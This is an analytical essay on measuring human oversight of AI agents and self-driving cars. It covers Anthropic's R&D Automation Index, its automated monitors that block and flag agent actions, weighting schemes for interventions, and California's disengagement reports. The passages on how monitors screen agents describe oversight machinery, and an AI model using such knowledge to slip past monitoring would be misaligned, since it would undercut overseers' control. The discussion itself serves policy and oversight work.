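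Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories covering the research cycle. One category is about running things, and it includes tasks such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. Where a task had parts that AI would plausibly automate at very different times, Epoch AI tried to split it. It then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
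|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1: Marginal | Occasional lookups, ideas or polishing | The same work as before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4: Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the output |
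| 5: Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The scale measures how useful AI is at the lower end and how much people direct it at the upper end. Moving from 0 to 1 means AI has started to help a little, with people just as much in charge as before. Moving from 4 to 5 may not make AI any more useful, but it takes people out of the task. A regulator interested in supervision should concentrate on ratings 3 to 5 and largely ignore differences among the lower ratings.

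Tasks rated 4 can involve very different amounts of intervention. One researcher might glance at an agent's finished experiment and approve it, while another corrects the agent six times along the way. Both tasks could get a 4 because both researchers are supervising.

Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective" and asks readers for corrections. It also says the list may go out of date, because AI systems may have other ways to share findings than the memos human researchers write. If nobody needs the memos, the memo-writing task might stay at a low rating forever without slowing anything down.

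### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic applied Epoch AI's scale to its own research and development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three groups of measurements, which cover how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first group includes the R&D Automation Index, which relabels Epoch AI's six ratings AL0 to AL5.

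A Chinese press report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and compiled a list of about 15,000 tasks in developing its models. It grouped these into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how each kind of work was done and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels.

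Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached AL4 in 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so more than 64% was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely. Mint describes AL5 as the level at which an AI system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involved.

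#### How much the Claude ratings can bear

The obvious weakness is that Claude was judging work by Claude. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications in the earlier study of tool calls, they found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. The same mistake here would make the 26% too low. The figure could also be too high, because a researcher may write on Slack that Claude ran an experiment without mentioning that they had to correct it three times.

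A steady bias is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Suppose the grader wrongly rates one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4. With over 64% of the work at AL3, this could account for about seven of the 26 percentage points. But it would have made the same mistake with February's work, and it rated less than 1% of that as AL4. So either the error is much rarer than one in ten, or very little work was at AL3 in February, in which case AI's role would have grown a lot anyway.

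Anthropic drew up the task list from July's records, so it should describe August's work well, but it may leave out work that was common in February and had disappeared by July. If people stopped doing those tasks because AI had made them unnecessary, the index would not capture that part of the change.

Outsiders could settle some of these doubts. According to 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a detailed summary on a Korean developers' forum, outside verification of the index would need a common method and a check of the Claude grader by a third party or another company's model. People could also grade a random few hundred of the 15,000 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings and publish how often they agreed. Cihon and colleagues did this kind of check with three raters, which revealed their weakest category.

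Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, who would monitor measurements like these with about as much access as its own risk assessors have. The public may still learn only part of what they find. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with the power to see confidential records could judge a figure like the 26% better than the public could, though it might still find the evidence ambiguous.

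#### Levels and actual oversight

Anthropic's figures on oversight show why a level can't substitute for an intervention rate. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 over the month. Software made these blocks, so they don't count as interventions in the sense used here. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

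Researchers also supervise the agents they work with, and those two systems don't count that supervision. AL4 work has a supervisor by definition, but a reader who knows only that 26% of the work is at AL4 can't tell whether its supervisors spend two minutes or 20 on each agent hour.

### Turning categories into shares

The index gives each task one of six coarse labels, but the share of work at a given level can take any value from 0 to 100%. A regulator could therefore use that share as a graded measure, tracking it month by month or setting a cut-off on it. The same method works for other schemes. A carmaker could report the share of its customers' miles driven with a Level 2 feature on, and a software company could report the share of its agents' tasks in which the user is at most an observer.

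A share depends on its denominator, just as an intervention rate does. If each of Anthropic's 378 most detailed categories counted equally, 26% at AL4 would be about 98 categories. If those were quick tasks that took up 5% of working hours, the share measured by time would be only 5%. Weighting by cost or importance would give other results.

Equal weighting also makes the share depend on how finely the work is divided. Suppose two of a company's ten categories are at AL4, a share of 20%. If the company splits one of those two, such as writing experiment code, into five narrower categories, then six of its 14 categories are at AL4 and the share rises to 43%, even though nobody is working differently. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the list of categories, but a fixed list goes out of date quickly in a field like AI research. Weighting by working time is less sensitive to such splits,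 because splitting a category also splits its hours.

Shares can also exaggerate a gradual change. Suppose that on 25 of a company's 100 categories, the time people spend directing AI falls from 11 to nine minutes per agent hour, and the grader treats anything above ten minutes as close direction. The share at AL4 jumps from 0 to 25%, even though supervision of that work has fallen by less than a fifth. Anthropic's increase may not be of this kind, but readers can't tell from the share alone. A much bigger drop, from nine minutes to one, wouldn't change the share, because the work would stay at AL4. Reporting the human minutes per agent hour within each level would show both changes.

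### What averaging loses

Reducing the shares to an average level hides how much work is done at each level. A company with half its work at AL2 and half at AL4 has an average of 3, but so does a company with everything at AL3, or one with half its work at AL1 and half at AL5. In the last of these companies, half the work goes on with little or no human involvement.

An average also weights the steps between levels equally. Moving a tenth of the work from AL0 to AL1 raises the average by 0.1, and so does moving a tenth from AL4 to AL5. But the first change might mean that people have started using AI to polish their reports, while the second removes the people who approve the results.

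The arbitrary spacing can determine which of two companies looks more automated. In this table, Firm A has roughly the distribution Anthropic reported for August, and Firm B is invented.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Share at AL2 | 10% | 40% |
| Share at AL3 | 64% | 30% |
| Share at AL4 | 26% | 10% |
| Share at AL5 | 0% | 20% |
| Average level | 3.16 | 3.10 |
| Average if AL5 counts as 6 | 3.16 | 3.30 |

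Firm A ranks slightly ahead with the usual numbers, but Firm B ranks ahead if removing the supervisor counts as two steps and AL5 is therefore scored as 6. The definitions of the levels don't determine which numbering is right.

The share of work at each level doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered, and comparing shares sometimes settles which company has the higher average. If one company's share of work at or above each level is at least as large as another's, and larger at or above at least one, its average will be higher however the levels are spaced. Neither Firm A nor Firm B meets this condition, because A has a larger share at AL3 or above (90% against 60%) and B has a larger share at AL4 or above (30% against 26%). A uses AI more widely and B supervises it less, so a regulator has to decide which of these it cares about.

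Averaging across different attributes is worse still. Cihon and colleagues didn't combine their five grades into one score, and their results show why that was wise. They classed an application called GPT-Academic as always consulting the user and another called AutoTx as never doing so. But if the lower, middle and higher grades count as 1, 2 and 3, GPT-Academic averages 2.4 and AutoTx 2.2, which makes GPT-Academic seem more autonomous. Its average is higher because it can take a wider range of actions, reach more of its environment and let its agents interact without a limit. Those are good reasons to worry about what it could do, but a regulator who used the average to judge which application has a person in the loop would pick the wrong one.

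## Weighting different kinds of intervention

A plain count of interventions, like an average level, hides differences in supervision, because a click on "approve" and an urgent decision to cut off an agent's bank access each count as one. A regulator can correct for this by weighting each kind of intervention before adding them up, but the choice of weights can determine which of two agents seems to get more supervision.

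### Seven kinds of intervention

The clerks who supervise the invoice-paying agent described earlier could intervene in at least seven ways.

| Kind | Example | What it may show about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The clerk allows a payment | Very little, if every payment needs a click |
| Answer | The agent asks which account to use, and the clerk replies | It lacked information and asked for it |
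| Hint | The clerk writes "check the currency" and leaves the rest to the agent | It was stuck or on the wrong track |
| Correction | The clerk changes £5,000 to £500 | It made a mistake |
| Restart | The clerk closes a frozen run and begins again | Its software failed |
| Takeover | The clerk pays the invoice herself | It couldn't finish, or she thought she would be quicker |
| Emergency stop | The clerk cuts off the agent's bank access while payments are going out | Somebody feared serious harm |

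Counting every intervention equally is misleading whether a rule sets a minimum or a maximum intervention rate. An agent that asks ten sensible questions looks worse under a maximum than one that needs two emergency stops, and 200 approvals given without reading count for more toward a minimum than 15 real corrections.

The kinds of intervention are also hard to tell apart in practice. When Anthropic grouped the reasons people interrupt Claude Code, the largest group combined missing context with corrections, so the published figures don't separate hints from corrections. In another 5% of interruptions, users changed the requirements partway through the task. A log might record these as corrections even though the agent had done nothing wrong. A regulator would therefore need to publish definitions with examples, and a rule for mixed cases. If a clerk stops the agent, fixes the amount and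 then pays the invoice herself, the rule might count only the takeover.

### The weighted rate

The weighted intervention rate multiplies the count of each kind by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the units of work:

weighted rate = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ) ÷ units of work

Here n is the number of interventions of a given kind, w is the weight for that kind, and k is the number of kinds. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary intervention rate. Suppose two systems have the following interventions per 100 tasks.

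| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 20 | 0 |
| Corrections | 0 | 8 |
| Takeovers | 1 | 0 |
| Score if every kind has a weight of 1 | 21 | 8 |
| Score if approvals weigh 0, corrections 1 and takeovers 5 | 5 | 8 |

System 1 looks far more closely supervised with equal weights, but System 2 does with the other weights. Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, so doubling every weight would not change it. Every score would double, though, so a regulator with a legal cut-off would have to double that too.

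The right weights also depend on the purpose of the rule. Giving approvals zero weight makes sense under a ceiling, because a compulsory click is weak evidence of how much help the agent needs. Under a floor, zero weight would be unfair to a firm whose clerk reads all 20 invoices before approving them, since she is supervising the agent even if she finds nothing wrong. A regulator who uses both a floor and a ceiling will probably need two sets of weights.

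### ALFUS, an early attempt at weighting

Robotics engineers had run into this problem by 2003, when NIST brought together government laboratories, military users and contractors to agree on a way to describe the autonomy of unmanned vehicles. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes the resulting framework, which scores a vehicle on its independence from humans, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its environment. Huang and colleagues explain why all three are needed by describing a washing machine, which needs no help during a wash but which nobody considers highly autonomous.

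The score for human independence combines several measures, including the operator's workload and the ratios of operator interaction time and human planning time to mission time. The framework also ranks human input by its level of detail, from assigning a whole mission to choosing a route to controlling individual motors. A vehicle that needs one instruction about its goal therefore counts as more independent than one that needs one instruction about its steering.

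ALFUS also scores how the machine communicates. A robot that finds the right person and negotiates with them scores highest. One that asks its operator for approval scores lower, and one that relies on people to decide what to communicate scores lowest. An agent that asks a good question would therefore get credit under ALFUS, whereas a plain intervention ceiling would count the question against it.

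The working group had not settled how to weight these measures when it published the framework. Users could give a measure only a weight of one, or zero if it was irrelevant. Yet the worked example for a planned software tool gives one measure a weight of 1 and another a weight of 1.2. The measures score 6 and 8, so the combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8. A weighted average would normally divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, which gives about 7.1. If both scores were 10, the example's method would produce 11. One of the issues the document lists as needing more work is whether weights should add up to a fixed number.

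Huang and colleagues also point out that scores sometimes shouldn't be averaged. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out complex tactics on its own, however good its tactical software, so they suggest using the lower of the two scores. The same applies to supervision. If an accounts department answers all its agent's questions within a minute but can't stop the agent in an emergency, an average would make its supervision look adequate.

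### Weighting by human time

The simplest way to weight interventions is by how long they take. A firm can time a sample of each kind and use the averages as weights. Suppose an approval takes 10 seconds, a correction four minutes and a takeover 25 minutes. System 1 then requires about 28 minutes of human time per 100 tasks, and System 2 requires 32. The score is easy to understand because it is measured in minutes of human time per unit of work.

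But the time an intervention takes is a poor measure of its importance. An emergency stop that saves the company may take one second, while reformatting an unimportant report may take half an hour. Time also depends on who intervenes. If a firm replaces an experienced clerk with a trainee who takes twice as long over each correction, the score for corrections doubles even though the agent hasn't changed.

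The ALFUS group also considered measuring operators' mental workload, which would distinguish a tense minute from an easy one. It proposed a scale of low, medium and high, but said that defining these levels would first require a study. Its suggested measures included the number of screens an operator handles, the number of mouse clicks or keystrokes, and how much of the time the operator can look away. These are easy to record, but none of them measures how hard the operator is thinking.

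### Weighting by information supplied

A hint that gives away the answer helps an agent more than one that tells it to try again. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure this difference in bits, the standard unit of information. They were testing whether AI agents could carry out dangerous tasks, and wanted to estimate an agent's chance of succeeding alone even when success was too rare to observe. If an agent needed only a little help from an expert to complete the task, it was presumably close to managing without it.

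*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. At each step, the agent produces several possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert then reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks number i on the list, the help counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, which is 1 bit for the first option, about 2.6 for the second and about 6.8 for the tenth.

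The evaluator can turn the bits into an estimated probability of unaided success by multiplying 1 ÷ (i(i + 1)) across all steps, where i is the position of the option the expert picks. If the expert picks the first, third and second options over three steps, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or roughly 0.7%, which corresponds to about 7.2 bits of help.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that involved running code and solving logic and maths problems. They compared its estimates with how often the agents succeeded over 100 unaided attempts at each task. The estimates were consistently too low and correlated little with the real success rates. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the method was too unreliable for safety decisions.

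The paper attributes the underestimate to the formula. The expert has to pick a continuation even when almost any would work, and picking the first option still halves the estimate. An agent that only ever needed its first choice would get an estimate of 1 in 1,024 on a ten-step task, even though it might succeed every time. The tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are now old, but a newer model wouldn't fix this, because the estimate for a ten-step task can't go above 1 in 1,024 however good the agent is. Giving routine approvals a positive weight is much the same mistake.

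A fairer method would weight help according to how many of the continuations would have worked. If nine out of ten would have worked, choosing one of those nine supplies only about 0.15 bits, whereas if just one would have worked, choosing it supplies about 3.3 bits. However, the expert would have to judge every option at every step, and Højmark and colleagues already considered the original method hard to scale because of the expert time it required.

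Bits are also hard to count in everyday use, because people mostly type advice, such as "check the currency", instead of choosing from a list, and it isn't obvious how many bits that advice contains. Nor does the number of bits measure how much supervision a person provides. A random 12-character password drawn from the 94 characters on a standard keyboard contains about 79 bits, while a yes-or-no decision about whether to stop the agent contains at most one bit on average. A regulator who weighted by bits would therefore give supplying a password far more weight than preventing a disaster. Bits are more useful in a laboratory, where the evaluator controls the options, than in a firm's annual return.

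### Weighting by what would have happened otherwise

A regulator could instead weight an intervention by whether it made a difference. Aurora used a rough version of this idea before it launched its driverless trucks. Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025) defines its Autonomy Performance Indicator as the percentage of commercially representative miles on its planned launch route that meet one of three conditions:

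- The truck needed no support from a vehicle operator or anyone else on site.
- The truck drove itself with input from remote staff.
- The truck got on-site support, but Aurora decided through internal analysis, including simulation, that it hadn't needed it.

In effect, Aurora's indicator gave necessary on-site help a weight of one, and remote help and unnecessary on-site help a weight of zero. Excluding unnecessary help was sensible, since otherwise a cautious safety driver could lower the score of a truck that was driving well. But Aurora itself judged which help its trucks had needed, and its investors were waiting for the results. A regulator using such an indicator would want to know how many miles the company had excused on that basis and see the evidence for a sample of them.

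Aurora penalized on-site help because it expected this to be the most expensive kind of support. That makes the indicator useful to an investor, but a regulator concerned with safety might choose different weights. A truck that asked for remote advice at every junction could still score 100%. The indicator would also penalize a truck for needing a blown tyre changed, but not for receiving bad remote advice like that given to the Waymo car that passed a school bus.

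The indicator also shows that scoring miles and scoring whole trips can give very different results. Aurora's overall score reached 99% at the end of 2023, so the company shifted its focus to the percentage of loads that needed no on-site help. That was 79% in the last quarter of 2024, or 88% excluding the first two weeks, when there was a software problem. If 21 of 100 trips needed on-site help for 10 miles each, and every trip was 240 miles long, the trucks would need help on less than 1% of their miles but on 21% of their trips.

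Aurora expected about 90% of loads to need no on-site help by launch. Aurora's *Preparing for Driverless Operations* explains that the figure would never reach 100%, because somebody will always have to deal with blown tyres and other problems unrelated to driving. Aurora launched driverless operations at the end of April 2025, and its *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports more than 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June.

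A firm could estimate the effect of an intervention on an AI agent by rerunning the task without it. The firm would save a copy of the agent's environment from just before a clerk stepped in, then let the agent continue from that point without her, perhaps 20 times. If three of the runs ended in a wrong payment, the intervention would have a weight of 0.15, and if 18 did, the weight would be 0.9. The sum of the weights would estimate how many failures the supervisors prevented.

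Replays require detailed records and a safe copy of everything the agent can affect. They work well for code, but no firm can replay a negotiation with a supplier, because it can't return the supplier to its earlier state. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong also gets no credit from a replay, which would be unfair under an intervention floor.

A less laborious option is to estimate an average effect for each kind of help in a controlled test. METR (2026) reviews capability metrics built from two curves, which show the scores an agent and a human achieve with a given amount of money, tokens or time. A certifier could draw similar curves for an agent with different kinds of help. If the agent completes 60% of tasks alone, 66% with hints and 81% with corrections, then hints add six percentage points and corrections add 21, so a correction might have 3.5 times the weight of a hint if the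 agent received the same number of each. These weights would be averages, so they would poorly reflect the value of an unusually helpful hint.

### Weighting by stakes or reversibility

Stopping an agent from deleting a hospital's records matters more than stopping it from sending a duplicate meeting reminder. To account for this, a regulator needs someone to rate the actions that people intervene on. Anthropic tried this on a large scale in its February study, where Claude rated the risk of individual tool calls from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). The average rating was 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records, 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications, 2.2 for autonomous cryptocurrency trading and 1.7 for automatic meeting reminders.

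Using these ratings as weights, which Anthropic didn't propose, would make stopping a cryptocurrency trade count only about 1.3 times as much as stopping a meeting reminder. The ratings may put the actions in a sensible order, but a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice the harm of a rating of 2. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether some of the actions, including the trades, were real.

Reversibility is easier to judge. In the same study, only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls sampled, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible. A regulator could ask firms to report interventions on irreversible actions separately, and people could check many of the classifications by hand. But irreversible actions aren't always serious. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. Reversible actions can also do harm. A company might recover a mistaken payment but miss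 its payroll while it waits for the money.

Another weakness of weighting by stakes is that stakes describe the agent's action and not the human's contribution. If a clerk approves a £1 million payment without reading the invoice, stakes alone would give her click an enormous weight. A regulator could instead multiply the possible loss by the chance that the intervention prevented it. A correction with a 50% chance of preventing a £200 loss would then be worth £100, and an emergency stop with a 1% chance of preventing a £1 million loss would be worth £10,000. This is probably the best measure in principle, but it relies on guesses about rare events. If the emergency stop really had a 0.1% chance of preventing the loss, it would be worth only £1,000.

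### Who should set the weights

Firms could choose their own weights, as Aurora did for its indicator, because they have the best data on their own agents. But a firm could then pick weights that improve its score, and nobody could compare that score with another firm's. A standards body could produce common weights, although the history of ALFUS suggests this would be slow. After 17 workshops in about four years, the ALFUS group was still limited to zero and one.

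The regulator should choose the basis for the weights, because whether to weight interventions by time, prevented failures or stakes is a policy decision. A technical body could then estimate the weights from replays, controlled tests and accident records. The weights would have to differ between industries, since taking over a moving truck is very different from taking over the drafting of a memo. The regulator should publish the weights before the reporting year begins, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results.

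### Testing whether a ranking survives other weights

The ALFUS document left open how sensitive its scores were to small changes in the inputs. A regulator can test this for a weighted rate by finding the weights at which the ranking reverses. In the example above, with corrections weighted at 1 and takeovers at 5, System 1 overtakes System 2 once approvals are weighted above 0.15. If approvals stay at zero, it does so once takeovers are weighted above 8. Reasonable people could choose weights on either side of these thresholds, so the ranking is fragile.

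The regulator can also try a range of weights. System 1 has the higher score for about 73% of the combinations when corrections are weighted at 1, approvals from 0 to 0.5, and takeovers from 1 to 10, so the result depends on the weights. The 73% isn't the probability that System 1 gets more supervision, because it changes with the ranges the regulator chooses.

Claude Code is a more extreme case. By the earlier estimate, a new user approves about 40 more actions per session than an experienced user but interrupts about 0.16 fewer times. The new user will therefore seem to supervise more closely if an approval counts for more than 1/250 of an interruption, and hardly anyone could justify a weight that precisely.

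As with the shares of work at each level, some rankings can be settled without exact weights, by agreeing only on which kinds of intervention count for more. Suppose System 3 has three takeovers and five corrections per 100 tasks. It has fewer corrections than System 2, but its score will be higher as long as a takeover counts for more than a correction.

Chance can also reverse a ranking, especially when rare events have large weights. Suppose System 1 averages one takeover per 100 tasks in the long run, and takeovers occur independently. In about 26% of samples of 100 tasks, it will have two or more takeovers and score at least 10, above System 2's 8. A regulator should therefore require enough tasks to make the takeover count reasonably stable, or publish a margin of error with the score.

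### Publishing separate counts

A regulator can avoid much of this by publishing the count of each kind of intervention, along with the units of work. Readers who disagree with the official weights can then apply their own, including a weight of zero for approvals. The regulator can also use the separate counts to recalculate earlier years' rates when the weights change.

Separate rates for each kind of intervention preserve information that a single score loses. Suppose corrections have a weight of 1 and takeovers a weight of 5. If a firm's corrections fall from 10 to 5 per 100 tasks while its takeovers rise from 1 to 2, its score stays at 15. Yet the agent may have begun to fail in ways that clerks can't fix with a correction. The ALFUS group generally agreed that a single index was too simple to describe a vehicle's autonomy. Huang and colleagues asked whether scores of 5, 5 and 5 on the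 three axes were comparable with 2, 5 and 8, or 7, 2 and 6, which also add to 15.

Seven separate counts are harder to use than one score. Firms will advertise whichever count looks best, and busy buyers may not look at the rest. A law that imposes a duty at a particular level also needs a clear rule for deciding when that level has been reached. But the rule doesn't have to combine all seven counts. It could use emergency stops alone, for example, or treat takeovers and corrections separately. If a legislature wants a single weighted score, it should require firms to publish the counts behind it, so that others can check whether different weights would have changed the result.

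## California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars

From 2014, companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year how far the cars had driven and how often the self-driving system had disengaged. The DMV published the reports, and journalists used them to rank the companies. This was probably the longest public trial of an intervention rate reported to a regulator. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026, after years of complaints from companies and safety experts.

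### What companies had to report

The last version of the old rules, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with no driver, the second reason was that the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required switching off the technology.

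Every company with a testing permit had to report by 1 January on the 12 months to the end of November. The report covered the type of road where each disengagement happened, whether a driver was on board, and the cause, in language a non-technical person could understand. It also gave the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. Dividing disengagements by miles gives the intervention rate, though the press usually quoted the inverse, miles per disengagement.

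Companies also had to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated each disengagement. The DMV first shared this information with the reports for 2020, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). It helps readers distinguish cases where the car detects its own fault and hands over control from those where the driver spots a danger the software missed. The second kind is usually more worrying, although the driver may just have been cautious.

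### The published figures

VentureBeat reported that Waymo had 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2019, down from 0.09 in 2018. In 2020, Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had one disengagement per 28,520 miles, according to Crowe. The table combines some of VentureBeat's 2019 figures with Crowe's 2020 figures.

| Company and year | Autonomous miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
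|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2019 | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| Baidu, 2019 | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo, 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| Cruise, 2020 | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 |
| AutoX, 2020 | 40,734 | 2 | 20,367 |
| Mercedes, 2020 | 29,984 | 1,167 | 26 |
| Toyota, 2020 | 2,875 | 1,215 | 2.4 |

Taken at face value, Waymo's cars were more than 12,000 times as reliable as Toyota's in 2020.

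All permit holders drove about 2.9 million autonomous test miles in 2019. In the year to November 2025, they drove more than 9 million, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (February 2026). Companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, so a company's cars dropped out of the data just as they began to carry paying passengers. By comparison, Waymo's whole US fleet now covers 9 million miles in little more than two weeks.

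### Why the rates can't be compared across companies

Claims Journal reported in 2020 that Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo, Zoox and Aurora also tested in suburbs or on freeways, where human drivers usually need to intervene less often. Such differences can reverse a ranking of companies by disengagement rate, as in this invented example.

| | Firm X | Firm Y |
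|---|---|---|
| City miles | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| City disengagements | 18 | 4 |
| City miles per disengagement | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Freeway miles | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Freeway disengagements | 1 | 10 |
| Freeway miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Overall miles per disengagement | 5,263 | 7,143 |

A company can have fewer disengagements per mile than a competitor both in the city and on the freeway, yet more overall, if the competitor drives mostly where driving is easy. Readers of the California reports couldn't correct for this. The rule required companies to report the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, so readers couldn't calculate a company's rate for city streets alone.

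A company could also improve its figures by choosing easier roads. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, points out that a car could log many miles by circling an empty block before dawn, but its developers would learn very little. The law firm Fenwick (2020) notes that some companies accused competitors of choosing easier drives over time to simulate progress.

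Conversely, a company that takes on harder driving will look worse. Suppose its cars disengage five times in 100,000 dry miles, then 20 times in another 20,000 miles in the rain. Its overall figure falls from 20,000 miles per disengagement to 4,800, even if the software is as good as before. Koopman adds that better training for test drivers can also raise the disengagement rate, by making them quicker to take over.

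A company's reported disengagements also depend on why it is testing. Fenwick quotes the transport reporter Jack Stewart, who imagines a company that tests new, buggy software near its California headquarters while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona. California's reports would cover only the buggy software.

Small numbers of disengagements made the top of the table even less reliable. Waymo would have ranked below Cruise in 2020 if it had reported two more, and one more at AutoX would have cut its figure by a third.

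Comparing one company's figures over time is safer than comparing companies, but only if its routes and methods stay the same. Baidu went from 205 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 18,050 in 2019, an 88-fold increase that could reflect better engineering, easier roads or a new way of counting. Cruise went from 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 to 20,110 in the second. It attributed the increase to both upgrades and revamped testing procedures, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

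### Deciding which takeovers counted

The definition required companies to judge what would have happened without the takeover. When a test driver grabs the wheel near a pedestrian, the company has to decide whether safe operation required the driver to take over. Koopman imagines a company that reports a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would have hit something. Leaving out a takeover seems reasonable if the car would have missed the pedestrian by 20 feet, but not if it would have missed by an inch. He accepts that some takeovers shouldn't count, such as when the driver switches off autonomy to return to the garage.

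Aurora's internal records show another borderline case. According to VentureBeat, Aurora distinguished "reactionary" disengagements, when an operator fears that something unsafe is about to happen, from "policy" disengagements, when an operator takes over ahead of a situation the software hasn't yet learned to handle. If a driver takes over 100 yards before an unfamiliar type of junction, nothing has failed and there is no immediate danger. One company could reasonably report that takeover while another left it out. Toyota described almost all its disengagements as proactive takeovers by the safety driver, according to Fenwick, which may help explain its extraordinary rate.

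The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the reform, says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The rule's wording was much narrower, so even the DMV doesn't seem to have had a settled view of what companies had to report. Companies probably read the rule both ways too.

The descriptions of causes were no more consistent. Fenwick found that the most common phrase was "perception discrepancy", which could mean anything from a precautionary takeover to an extremely hazardous software fault. Other companies wrote "planned testing disengagement", which could mean that engineers had caused a fault deliberately or that the software was so immature that they expected it to fail. But Pony.ai described each incident in detail. Claims Journal quotes Jim McPherson, a lawyer specializing in autonomous transport,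 who thought that some of the companies' objections to the reports were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because the companies weren't explaining their disengagements adequately. That criticism seems fair, since the companies blamed the DMV for a lack of context that they themselves had failed to supply.

### Pressure on test drivers not to take over

The most serious objection is that the reports could have made testing more dangerous. A test driver's job is to take over before the car hurts someone, but every reported takeover made her employer look worse. Koopman argues that this penalizes companies that tell drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, and encourages others to have their drivers wait longer before intervening. In his example, a car is about to run a red light late at night. The driver sees that the road is clear and lets it happen, so there is no disengagement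 to report.

Chris Urmson, then Aurora's chief executive, similarly told Claims Journal that judging companies by their disengagement rate created an "odd incentive" and put pressure on drivers. Aurora's rate was unimpressive in 2019, at 10.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which gave him a reason to dislike the measure, but his criticism may still be valid.

Suppose a company's cars make 100 dangerous mistakes in 100,000 miles. Its drivers catch 99 of them and also take over 100 times when they didn't need to. If the company reports every takeover, its rate is one takeover per 503 miles. The company then tells its drivers to wait until they are sure they need to take over. Over the next 100,000 miles, the cars make 100 more dangerous mistakes. The drivers take over needlessly only 10 times but catch only 95 of the mistakes. The reported rate improves to one takeover per 952 miles, while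 uncaught mistakes rise from one to five.

Koopman doesn't accuse companies of doing this deliberately. The reports couldn't have shown whether any did, since they contained no record of takeovers that should have happened but didn't.

In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, Brad Templeton (2019) makes the more basic objection that California was measuring the wrong thing. He thinks the public has an interest in how safely companies test, not in how good their prototypes are. A bad prototype with an excellent safety driver may endanger nobody. He has proposed making companies pay at least two or three times what a negligent human driver would pay for a crash in the early years, and leaving them to work out how to avoid crashes.

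Judging companies by their crashes would remove the reason to discourage test drivers from taking over, because a late takeover could lead to a crash that counts against the company. But crashes are too rare to warn a regulator early. Fenwick counted 24 collision reports in California in roughly the first seven months of 2020, and in nearly all of the collisions another vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind. A regulator who relied on crashes alone might not learn that a company's drivers were inattentive until somebody had been killed.

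### Self-reporting without an audit

Companies counted their own disengagements, and the section of the rules on disengagement reports did not provide for audits. The DMV did punish companies that failed to file. Crowe reports that it suspended one, Kaizr, for testing on public roads without submitting a report. A false report would also have broken the rules, but an omitted disengagement was harder for the DMV to detect than a missing report.

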